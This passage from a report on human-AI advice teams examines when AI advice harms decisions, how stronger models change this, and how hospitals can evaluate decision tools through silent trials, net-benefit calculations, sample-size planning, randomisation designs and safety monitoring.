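| People accept wrong advice or reject right advice | Direct | Stronger when the argument is convincing, weaker when they can check it |
| People make less effort or lose skill | Direct for beginners over short periods | Probably stronger, because an assistant can do the whole task |
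| Too many alerts | Analogy | Weaker when the user asks for advice |
| No useful action to take | Analogy | Similar |
| Changes in workflow | Some direct evidence, from software | Probably stronger |
| Self-fulfilling predictions | Analogy | Weaker for most questions |

Alert fatigue should matter less because an assistant usually waits for a question, but that changes when it works on its own and keeps asking for permission. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless actions in a row may approve the next one without reading it, much as doctors dismiss repeated reminders. None of the trials above tested this.

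When no useful action is available, the kind of adviser makes little difference. If no treatment helps a patient's injured kidneys, an assistant's fluent explanation of the injury won't help the patient either. An assistant may suggest more options than an alert does, but the experts in the Kidney Action Team trial also did this, and their suggestions didn't help patients.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling only if advice based on it changes the predicted outcome. Summarising a contract or fixing a program involves no such prediction. But if a manager asks an assistant whether an employee is worth training, and withholds the training on its advice, the lack of training may cause the poor performance that the assistant predicted. This harm would be even harder to detect than harm from a risk score, because conversations seldom leave a list of predictions to compare with results.

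The direct evidence on skill comes from the experiments with programmers and with fraction problems. An assistant covers far more of a person's work than a polyp detector does, so its user could neglect several skills at once.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Every model in the main trials is old. One measure of a model's ability is its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. Dubach cites horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the programmers used in METR's first study, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress has also become harder to measure. Given the longer horizons, it is natural to expect the losses found with the old models to disappear.

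Some of these mechanisms should weaken as models improve. A model that can solve the brand case won't mislead consultants about it. Teams also gain from better models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people who had eight hours to speed up a program using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone in that comparison had an AI, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without one.

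Whether a stronger model removes a loss depends on what the team is compared with. Suppose a person alone gets 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Suppose also that the person accepts 34% of useful corrections and 20% of harmful ones, the rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues found across ten datasets.

| AI alone | Team | Team against the unaided person | Team against the AI alone |
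| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 741 | -9 | +141 |
| 750 | 776 | +26 | +26 |
| 900 | 812 | +62 | -88 |
| 990 | 833 | +83 | -157 |

Once the AI is right more than about 64% of the time, the team no longer does worse than the person alone. At about 78%, the team starts to do worse than the AI alone, and the gap grows as the AI improves. A more accurate AI gives people fewer chances to correct it and more chances to reject a right answer. The ChatBench data fit this pattern, since people did worse than GPT-4o but about as well as a much weaker model.

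People will change their habits over time. If they learn to trust a better model, they will accept more of its advice, and the loss will shrink. But they may also accept a larger share of its errors, which will be rarer and probably harder to spot.

Other losses depend on things that a stronger model doesn't necessarily change:

- **Missing context.** No model can use a fact that nobody has given it. A better one can ask for it, or search the files if it has access to them, so this problem may shrink. It will persist where the fact exists only in the user's memory and neither side realises that it matters.
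- **Unhelpful actions.** A more accurate warning of kidney injury doesn't make the available treatments work.
- **Lost skill.** People who can rely on a model for almost everything have less reason to practise, so this loss may grow.

People also give better models harder work. The programmers in METR's follow-up had already shifted towards kinds of tasks that suited the AI. If users keep moving towards the limit of what a model can do, they will keep encountering its failures, on tasks where they are less able to check the result. Average performance on last year's tasks would improve steadily without reflecting these failures.

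Loss against the unaided person should therefore become rarer on any fixed set of tasks, without disappearing from people's actual work.

### Letting the AI decide alone

If a person's overrides do more harm than good, an organisation can let the AI decide. Suppose the AI in the last row of the table is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and its users have learned to trust it. They accept 80% of the AI's useful corrections and 60% of its harmful ones. They correct about three of the AI's ten errors but reject its right answer in about 50 other cases. In this example, keeping a person involved to catch rare and serious errors is justified only if each error they correct would have done more than 16 times as much harm as each one they introduce.

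Such a ratio could be reasonable, since one missed heart attack may well be worse than 16 unnecessary blood tests. But an organisation that keeps people in charge for this reason should have some evidence that they catch serious errors in particular, rather than a random share of all errors.

Another objection is that the AI-alone score may not be achievable outside the experiment. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models scored 94.9% on complete scenarios written by doctors, but a real patient has to supply the facts, so removing the user would not produce that score. The same problem arises when a programmer's unwritten knowledge determines whether a change is acceptable. In the court study, by contrast, the files contain the evidence, so the assistant's score of 92.7% is close to what the court would get on similar cases without a reviewer.

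Deciding which cases to hand over is also hard. *AI, Take the Wheel* separates the choice to adopt an AI's answer after reading it from the choice to let the AI answer without reading its answer first. In the experiment, 23 experienced quiz players worked with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions the AI could answer for the team, and the team lost points if the AI was wrong. Players could mute the AI between rounds.

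Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI than they would have by leaving it on, and together the teams got 79% of the greatest possible benefit. So people can learn when to take away an AI's authority. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came after the best moment, when the AI had often already lost them points. A late correction does little harm in a quiz, but a hospital or a bank might make thousands of decisions before anyone notices a fault.

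The players also could not have relied on the AI's stated confidence to tell when it needed help. When people and AI disagreed, using that confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than chance. An organisation would need another way to identify cases where the AI needs help, such as its own records of where the AI fails.

Some objections remain even if the AI is more accurate. A person who loses a court case can appeal to a judge, who has to answer for the decision. Partly for this reason, the Los Angeles assistant leaves every final decision to court staff. One model may also repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a hundred reviewers make different mistakes. If people stop doing the work, the organisation slowly loses those who could tell that the AI is wrong.

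Letting the AI decide is therefore easiest to justify for work such as sorting documents or checking forms, where the facts are already on file, mistakes are easy to reverse and people's corrections have tended to make results worse. It is hardest to justify where only the user can supply the facts, or where people affected by the decision have a right to a human judgement.

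## Checks that can be made before anyone sees the advice

Before an adviser affects any patients, a hospital can use past records to see where it would have disagreed with staff. The hospital can also run a *silent trial*, recording the adviser's output on live cases without showing it to the people who make the decisions.

Suppose a hospital with 500 patients a day is considering a warning tool like the earlier sepsis model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 10 of those patients (2%) have sepsis, the tool would send 57 alerts a day, 8 of them correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend 9.5 hours a day on them.

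### Writing down what will change

The easiest check needs no data. The hospital writes down who will do what differently after each possible output, and why that should help the patient.

| Output | What staff do differently | Why it should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert for a patient nobody suspects | The nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and calls a doctor if there are signs of infection | Treatment starts earlier |
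| Alert for a patient already being treated | The nurse dismisses it | It doesn't, and it takes time |
| No alert | Nothing, and the usual rounds continue | It doesn't, and it does harm if the nurse takes it as an all-clear |

Only the first row contains a benefit. If nobody can fill in its last column, the hospital can stop there. According to Rosenberg, hospitals often install alerts because the risk prediction is good and leave doctors to work out what to do with it. *AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the outcome the hospital wants and reasoning backwards to what the model should predict.

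### Accuracy where the advice would change a decision

The hospital needs a record of what staff decided without the tool. It can then run the tool on the same cases and look only at the disagreements, which are the cases where the tool could change a decision. The tool is usually less accurate in these cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the AI was right 92% of the time overall but only 71% of the time when it disagreed with the person.

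Suppose staff already know about five of the eight patients whom the sepsis tool correctly flags each day. The tool then finds three new cases a day. About one in seven of all its alerts is correct, but only 3 of the 52 alerts about patients nobody suspected are correct, or about one in 17. Finding each new case takes more than three hours of staff time.

The hospital should also consider patients for whom the tool gives no alert. Suppose staff already know about one of the two patients with sepsis that the tool misses. If the lack of an alert reassures them, they may stop investigating that patient, which would reduce the tool's gain from three cases to two.

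What staff already know is hard to establish. Wong and colleagues measured this by the first order for antibiotics or a sepsis test, but a nurse may have been worried for hours by then. The hospital could instead ask nurses at the start of each shift which patients they are worried about and how likely each is to have sepsis.

Those estimates would also help measure overlap, the share of the tool's evidence that staff already have. The hospital converts the nurses' and the tool's probabilities to log-odds, then regresses the nurses' log-odds on the tool's among patients with the same outcome. In the model by Kong and colleagues, the slope of the regression line equals the overlap. If a rise of 1 in the tool's log-odds goes with an average rise of 0.6 in the nurses', the overlap is 0.6. This assumes that both sets of probabilities reflect the strength of the evidence. Overconfident nurses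 would make the overlap look larger than it is.

A simpler test is to take patients the nurses considered equally likely to have sepsis and see whether those with higher scores from the tool had it more often. If they didn't, the tool adds nothing to the nurses' judgement.

### Counting alerts in a silent trial

Tests on past records can mislead because live data may look different. In a silent trial, the hospital connects the tool to its live systems but leaves care unchanged. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, write that such trials can also help choose thresholds, test how the tool fits into the workflow and check whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. They consider silent trials under-used.

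The advantage of a silent trial over monitoring the tool after launch is that nobody acts on the predictions, so they cannot cause or prevent the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge them.

The number of alerts is often the most useful result. The figure of 57 a day excludes repeated alerts for the same patient. If each flagged patient set off three alerts and each repeat took two minutes to dismiss, staff would spend another 3.8 hours a day dismissing repeats. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), silencing the model for four hours after each alert substantially reduced the repeats.

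A hospital can first use stored data to try out different intervals between predictions and different pauses after alerts. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) did this for children in intensive care. It simulated predictions every 1, 2 or 12 hours, with pauses of 0, 12 or 24 hours after each alert, and compared the number of alerts with the number from the unit's existing warning tool.

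Timing also matters. If one of the three new alerts a day usually arrives ten minutes before a doctor would have noticed the problem anyway, the tool effectively adds only two cases a day.

### Silent trials that changed a tool

The clearest published example comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a test of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that will need surgery. On past images, the model had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

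The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

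More testing on the old images would probably have missed this fault. The repair did not prove that the model was useful. We estimate from the published rates that only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged in the second trial needed surgery. Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked for different groups. It caught every blocked kidney in girls, but there were only six.

Smaller drops in performance are common. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC was 0.61 on 5,882 appointments, down from 0.65 in earlier validation. One likely reason is that the mix of appointments was changing. The most informative input was whether staff had left the reason for the appointment blank, which became less common over the years. A test lasting a few weeks could easily have missed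 this gradual change.

Newer systems have the same problem. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), an AI system read 884 clinical notes over three months to find immune-related side effects. It did somewhat worse on these than on older notes, and its severity grades matched human reviewers' in 62% of the notes.

Other hospitals have used silent periods to adjust alerts that follow simple rules. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a warning about prescriptions for opioids and similar drugs. The researchers ran it silently for a month to test the programming and see how often it would fire, and for another month to adjust the criteria. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* describes a kidney-injury alert in Calgary that ran silently for 30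 days on 14 hospital units while researchers counted the alerts by location and severity.

Some tools never get past the silent trial. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the one at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard". She doesn't name the tools or give numbers, so we can't tell how often they fail there. Researchers may be less likely to write papers about tools their hospitals abandoned. If so, published examples make failing tools look easier to repair than they are.

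A hospital is more likely to drop a bad tool if it decides beforehand what result would count as failure. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* describes a three-step test for alerts about duplicate opioid orders. Because false alarms are so common, the investigators first measured the share of alerts that were correct in a small sample. They then measured accuracy more thoroughly before looking at clinical impact. Alerts that failed a step went back for changes.

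### Weighing new cases against wasted checks

Whether three new cases a day are worth 9.5 hours of staff time depends on how much a case matters compared with a wasted check. *Net benefit* puts the two on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

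where w is the value of avoiding one false positive, measured in true positives. It follows from the *threshold probability*, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. A hospital that would make up to 20 checks to find one case has a threshold of 5%. It accepts 19 wasted checks for each case, so w is 1/19.

The sepsis tool has a net benefit of 0.0108 per patient, or 5.4 cases a day, which makes it as useful as a tool that found 5.4 cases a day with no false alarms. The net benefit is zero for checking nobody and −15.8 cases a day for checking all 500 patients, so the tool looks very good by this measure.

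But the hospital's staff already find some of the cases without the tool, so the tool should be compared with what they do now. If we count only the three new cases and treat the other 54 alerts as wasted checks, the net benefit is 3 − 54/19, or about 0.2 cases a day, which makes the tool barely worth having.

Changing the alert threshold changes this balance. The table assumes that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and that staff already know about some of the cases at each setting.

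| | Lower threshold | Original | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Alerts per day | 107 | 57 | 21 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| New to staff | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Staff hours per day | 17.8 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Net benefit, all correct alerts | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Net benefit, new cases only | −1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The usual calculation slightly favours the original threshold, but counting only new cases clearly favours the higher one. This result depends on which cases the higher threshold loses. In the table, staff are assumed to have already known about one of the two lost cases. If they knew about neither, the tool would add only one new case a day at the higher threshold, and its net benefit would be slightly below zero. This is a real risk because the cases with the highest scores are often the most obvious ones.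 A silent trial can check for it.

Hospitals also differ in how many wasted checks they would accept, so *decision curve analysis* repeats the calculation for a range of threshold probabilities. With the numbers in the table, the higher alert threshold is best for hospitals that would accept about 10 to 35 wasted checks per new case. Hospitals that would accept fewer are better off without the tool, and those that would accept more are better off with the original setting.

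Vickers and colleagues warn against using the decision curve to decide how many wasted checks are acceptable. Doctors should first agree on a reasonable range and then see whether the tool does best across it. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries gave a range of risk thresholds from 5% to 40%. They also reject the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

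Real tools often look worse when researchers compare them with existing care. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* simulated models that would prompt doctors to consider palliative care. At about six alerts a day, each model needed 5 to 11 alerts for every patient expected to benefit, but only two could improve on what doctors already did. The comparison favoured the new tools in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, where machine-learning models produced fewer alerts and a higher net benefit than the existing score at all but the highest sensitivities.

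The hospital can also change who receives the alerts. Suppose a nurse in a central office spends four minutes on each of the 57 daily alerts and passes 20 of them to the wards. Ward staff then spend 3.3 hours a day on alerts instead of 9.5, and the nurse spends 3.8. This is worthwhile if the nurse passes on all three new cases, but the nurse has never met the patients and may discard one of those cases.

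### Whether the action helps the patients it would reach

Net benefit counts each case found as a gain, which makes sense only if finding it leads to something useful. Vickers and colleagues show how the threshold depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth giving only to people with a risk above 10%. If it reduced the risk by a fifth, it would be worth giving to anyone with a risk above 5%. If it did not reduce the risk at all, it would not be worth giving at any level of risk.

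Suppose earlier treatment would reduce the risk of death among patients newly found by the sepsis tool from 20% to 17%. Finding three such patients a day would then save about 33 lives a year, and each life saved would take roughly 105 staff hours. The hospital can compare that with other uses of the same hours. It should also subtract any harm caused by unnecessary antibiotics.

The evidence for the 3-point reduction has to come from patients like those the tool would add. Most treatment trials enrol people whose doctors have already recognised the disease. The patients whom staff miss may be less ill and have less to gain, or they may have unusual symptoms and respond differently. Data from an earlier randomised trial are best, and uplift modelling can search them for the patients who benefit.

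Without a trial, the hospital can try *off-policy evaluation*, which *AI as an intervention* recommends alongside silent trials. This uses records of past treatment to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed a different rule, such as treating everyone the tool flags. It works only if the records show why staff treated some patients and not similar ones. If doctors treated the patients who looked sickest, and nobody recorded how those patients looked, the estimate will be wrong.

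### Checks that the new workflow would remove

Last, the hospital compares the planned workflow with the present one. It lists every step the plan would remove, shorten or give to someone else and, for each one, counts the cases that no other step catches.

Suppose the hospital wants to free up the 9.5 hours by cancelling an evening round in which a senior nurse looks at every patient. Staff currently find six of the ten sepsis cases, five that the tool would flag and one that it would miss. With both the tool and the round, they could find nine. But if staff find the one that the tool would miss only during the evening round, cancelling the round leaves at most eight, and the gain falls from three cases to at most two.

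The silent trial can supply these numbers because the round still takes place while the tool runs in the background. After the launch, it would be too late to find out what the round used to catch.

### From silent trial to live use

There is little formal guidance on silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises an international review which found that researchers run them in very different ways. Some measured things of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, a co-author, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

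More guidance exists for the next stage, when a few staff start using the tool with real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist based on the views of 151 experts from 18 countries. Researchers who follow it should describe the intended users and patients, where the tool fits into care, how users saw its output, how often they agreed with it and why they departed from it. They should also report errors, harms, changes to the tool or the workflow, and how users' performance changed with practice.

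DECIDE-AI covers what researchers should report, so they can satisfy it by explaining that they did not measure something. The guideline has no item on users' trust in the tool because the experts who developed it knew of no accepted way to measure trust. Vasey and colleagues say that even thorough testing with users beforehand will not reliably reveal every problem that appears in live use.

Checks made before anyone sees the advice cannot show how people will respond to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a silent trial in the British National Health Service, in which the tool's output was hidden from radiologists. The results helped the researchers configure the tool and prepare its safety documents. Hiding the output protected patients because radiologists could not defer to it, but it also prevented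 the trial from measuring how much they would defer if they saw it.

Small differences in how staff respond to alerts can determine whether a tool helps or harms. At the original threshold, the sepsis tool has a net benefit of 0.2 cases a day if staff check every alert and recognise all three new cases. If they check every alert but wrongly dismiss one of the three, the net benefit falls to −0.9.

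Usability tests and silent trials can leave open how clinicians will respond to alerts, as an American project on palliative care in emergency departments shows. According to *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool*, ten staff members who tried the tool gave it an average usability score of 92.5, well above the 85 that counts as excellent. During four weeks when the alerts were hidden from clinicians, the tool's three alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits. After the launch, emergency clinicians received 106 alerts about patients who had already recorded their wishes for future care, and 38% of these patients got a consultation with palliative care or social work. Neither the usability score nor the silent count could have predicted that percentage. Because the project had no comparison group whose alerts stayed hidden after the launch, it is also unknown how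 many of those patients would have had the consultation anyway.

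## Experiments with users before full deployment

The next step after a silent trial is to show some people the adviser's output. An organisation can begin with past or invented cases, where mistakes harm nobody. If the results are good, it can give the adviser to a randomly chosen group of staff or sites and compare them with the rest.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. Fewer than one in five examined how the effect of the advice changed as people got used to it.

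### Testing the team on simulated cases

A simulated test should measure people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. In the court experiment, Worledge and colleagues put the assisted and unaided students in separate rooms. They also ran the assistant alone on the same court files, which they had not used to develop it.

The participants should be people who will use the tool, and they should work with the AI that will be deployed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI. Simulating the AI lets researchers choose its errors, but a real AI's errors may be harder to notice.

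People also behave differently when they know that a test is artificial. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced mammogram readers in a laboratory wanted to call back between 18.5% and 34% of women for more tests, compared with the usual rate of about 10% at a first screening in Australia. The readers knew that no real woman would be called back, and they may have expected more cancers than usual.

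Testing at a realistic prevalence requires many cases, however. Radiologists in standard Swedish screening find about one cancer in 200 mammograms, so a realistic test of 200 mammograms would contain only one or two cancers. Researchers can add cancer cases to measure how many the team catches, then run a longer test at the normal rate to measure false alarms and time spent.

Cases where the AI is wrong pose the same problem. The break-even condition depends on how often people accept wrong advice, but an AI that is 95% accurate gives only two wrong answers in 40 cases. Adding more errors may change how people respond to the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a user who follows advice less after seeing many errors or many warnings, and more after getting advice on most cases. Raji and Liu base these assumptions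 on earlier psychological research rather than a new experiment, but all three are plausible.

One compromise is to keep the AI's normal error rate for most of the session and put the extra errors near the end. Researchers should then report results separately for right and wrong advice, and weight them by how often each occurs in practice. If the AI is right in 70% of test cases but 90% of real ones, the results for right advice should get 90% of the weight in the overall average.

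| | People alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the AI is right | 82% | 90% |
| Cases where the AI is wrong | 70% | 55% |
| Average in the test | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| Average at the real error rate | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The raw test result suggests that the AI hardly helps, but in practice it would add almost six percentage points.

Recording each person's answer before and after the advice shows which corrections they accept. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. But answering first can make people reluctant to change their answers, so if the real tool will show its advice immediately, another group should test it without answering first. Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance without asking for a first answer, by counting the cases in which an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation and an unaided student judged the same case correctly.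 This is less precise because the two students may differ in ability.

Time pressure should match the real job too. Worledge and colleagues' website cut off each case after ten minutes and marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied, so students could miss defects simply because they ran out of time. The unaided students also had a checklist that court staff do not normally use, which probably made them more accurate than the staff the assistant would help.

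Each feature of a simulated test can reveal a different problem:

| Feature of the test | Problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Results for people, the AI and the team | A loss against either baseline |
| Answers before and after advice | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Varying how much of the AI's evidence people have seen | Double-counting |
| Records of time spent and documents opened | Reduced effort |
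| Other work to do, and a realistic number of alerts | Lack of attention |
| Asking what the person would do next | Correct advice that leads to no useful action |
| A final set of cases without the AI | Failure to learn, or an early loss of skill |

A test lasting an afternoon will miss alert fatigue that builds up over weeks and loss of skill over months. It also can't show whether managers will cut staff, whether patients will recover, or whether the predictions will change the outcomes they predict.

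### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose people are right 80% of the time without the AI, and researchers want to detect a fall to 77%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real (the *power* of the test), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If every decision is independent, each arm needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²

or about 2,940 decisions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

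Decisions by the same person are correlated because some people are better at the task than others. If each person judges m cases and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. With 40 cases per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so each arm needs about 8,700 decisions, or 217 people.

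Having each person judge more cases reduces the number of people needed, but at this correlation each arm still needs at least 147. The cases also have to vary across people, because if everyone judges the same 40, the result may be precise for those cases but weak evidence about others.

Few trials are this large. Wang and Baiocchi found medians of 89 people per trial and 28 decisions per person. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups and with the same correlation, could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it was to about 73% or lower.

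Researchers can reduce the number of people by having each one work both with and without the AI, for example on 20 cases each way. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in ability. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a multiplier for designs of this kind. If we treat each person as a cluster of decisions, it is

1 + (n/2 − 1)ρ − (n/2)η

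where n is the total number of decisions per person and η is the correlation between a person's decisions with the AI and their decisions without it.

| Each person's 40 cases | η | Multiplier | People needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All with the AI, or all without it | – | 2.95 | 434 |
| 20 each way | 0.02 | 1.55 | 228 |
| 20 each way | 0.04 | 1.15 | 170 |
| 20 each way | 0.05 | 0.95 | 140 |

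An experiment needs fewer participants if each person works both with and without the AI. The reduction is largest when people who do well without the AI also do well with it. But working with the AI may change how people work afterwards, so half of the participants should start with the AI and half without it. Nobody should see the same case twice within a short time.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of decisions needed from 2,940 to about 5,000. The stricter level guards against reporting effects that don't exist, but it suits a safety test less well, because missing a real harm may be worse than reporting a false one.

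### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

After a successful simulation, a hospital can try the tool on real patients. The hospital has to decide whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole sites.

| Randomise | Main advantage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Needs the fewest patients | The same clinicians treat both groups |
| Clinicians | Shows how habits and skills change | Patients may see clinicians from both groups |
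| Sites | Includes changes in staffing and workflow | Needs many sites |

*Contamination* occurs when the tool affects the control group. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, which tests a warning about antipsychotic drugs for older people, randomises clinicians to avoid this. If it randomised patients instead, a doctor who learned from the warning to avoid these drugs would also prescribe them less to patients in the control group. With language-model assistants, people in the control group may also use an AI on their own.

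*Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a rule of thumb that randomising groups is justified if contamination is likely to exceed 30%. This is reasonable because if 30% of control patients in effect get the intervention, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it. Randomising groups also requires more patients, but often fewer than twice as many if the groups are small.

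Randomising patients can make the control group's care worse than usual. According to *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a doctor who gets alerts about some patients may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The trial would then make the alerts look better than they are.

A trial that gives the tool to only some users or cases can also give a misleading estimate of what happens when everyone gets it. Suppose nurses respond to half of their correct alerts when they get 20 alerts a day, but to only 35% when they get 40. A trial that shows alerts for half of the patients would measure a 50% response rate, but the rate would fall to 35% after the full launch. Raji and Liu raise a related concern about the Wisconsin bail trial, in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants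 alike may ignore a score that is missing for half of them. Wang and Baiocchi note that the trial's researchers found no sign that one case affected the next, but that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Randomising clinicians avoids some of these problems but doesn't work everywhere. In the kidney-alert trial, Wilson and colleagues randomised patients because many clinicians treated each one. The alerts reached a median of seven clinicians per patient. If a random half of the clinicians had received alerts, about 98% of patients with seven clinicians would have been treated both by clinicians who received alerts and by clinicians who didn't.

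Randomising sites captures the most of a tool's effects but requires the most patients. Suppose a trial has six hospitals with about 1,000 patients each, and the correlation between patients at the same hospital is only 0.01. The trial needs about 11 times as many patients as it would if they were independent, so its 6,000 patients provide as much information as about 550 independent ones. Each hospital can instead alternate between using the tool and not using it, which *The use of the cluster randomized crossover design in clinical trials* calls a cluster randomised crossover. This works for an alert that staff can forget about when it is off, but less well for a tool that changes their habits.

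Hospitals often prefer a staggered introduction, in which every site eventually gets the tool, in random order. This is easier to organise, but other changes over time can distort the result, as the pandemic did in the Saudi sepsis trial.

### Measuring habits and lost skill

Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that an ordinary trial combines. Suppose that, three months into a trial, clinicians with different histories judge similar cases:

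| Clinicians' history | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Using the AI for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it for three months and still have it | 82% |
| Used it for three months and have just lost it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of six points. The *habituation effect*, the change that comes with repeated use, is a loss of four points, which leaves an overall gain of two. The *skilling effect*, the change in what people can do without the AI, is also a loss of four points. A trial that compared only regular users with people who never had the AI would measure the overall gain of two points but none of these three effects separately.

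To measure all of these, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*, which divides clinicians into four groups: some always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. The design assumes that clinicians don't influence one another, which is doubtful if they share a ward or compete for the same beds.

The double wedge design also needs many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi simulated users who agree with the AI more often the more they use it. The design estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising individual cases once there were about 175 clinicians if regular use raised agreement by up to 20 percentage points, or about 3,700 if it raised agreement by up to five points. But randomising cases can't measure lost skill without further assumptions, so a smaller hospital may still prefer a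 simple version of the double wedge.

After the launch, a hospital can keep checking for lost skill by switching the AI off on random days. Suppose 19 doctors each do 40 colonoscopies a month and work without the AI one day in ten, which gives 76 examinations a month without it. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% takes about 810 examinations from before the launch and 810 without the AI afterwards, and more if we account for the correlation between one doctor's results. The hospital would need almost 11 months to collect the second 810. It would also need a comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, because otherwise a change in the patients could look like a loss of skill, as may have happened in Poland.

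Patients can still get the AI's help with scans on those days, because the hospital can run it in the background and show its output after the doctor has recorded an answer. But a doctor who knows the AI will check the scan later may search less carefully, so the results could exaggerate the loss of skill.

### Safety monitoring in the kidney-alert trial

To judge a live trial, the hospital should track deaths and complications, tests and treatments, staff time, and the outcomes of patients the tool did not flag, in addition to accuracy. It should compare these between sites and groups of patients, because an average can hide harm at some sites or to some groups, as it may have done in the kidney-alert trial.

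That trial had an outside safety board, which assessed the data four times, including a formal interim analysis after half of the patients had enrolled. The guidelines were to stop the trial if the p-value was 0.001 or less for a benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm. Each hospital could also stop on its own. But none of the board's analyses separated the hospitals, so harm at two small hospitals could go unnoticed when combined with the results of four larger ones.

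Separating the results of the two non-teaching hospitals would probably not have stopped the trial at the halfway point. If these hospitals had enrolled half of their patients by then, with the same death rates as at the end, the p-value would have been about 0.04, well above the threshold for harm. They may have enrolled fewer than half, because they started the alerts later than some of the other hospitals. The board would have needed both separate results and a lower standard of evidence for taking a closer look.

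A lower standard means more false alarms. If the tool has no effect and a board tests six hospitals once each at the 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will appear to be harmed. Repeated tests raise this further. A weak signal should therefore lead to an investigation, and only a strong one should automatically switch the tool off. A hospital could agree on rules like these before it starts:

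| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| More deaths with the tool at any site, p below 0.05 | The board reviews those patients' records within a week and can pause the tool |
| More deaths at any site or overall, p below 0.005 | The hospital switches the tool off |
| Staff miss more cases among unflagged patients than before | The hospital pauses the tool and changes the workflow |
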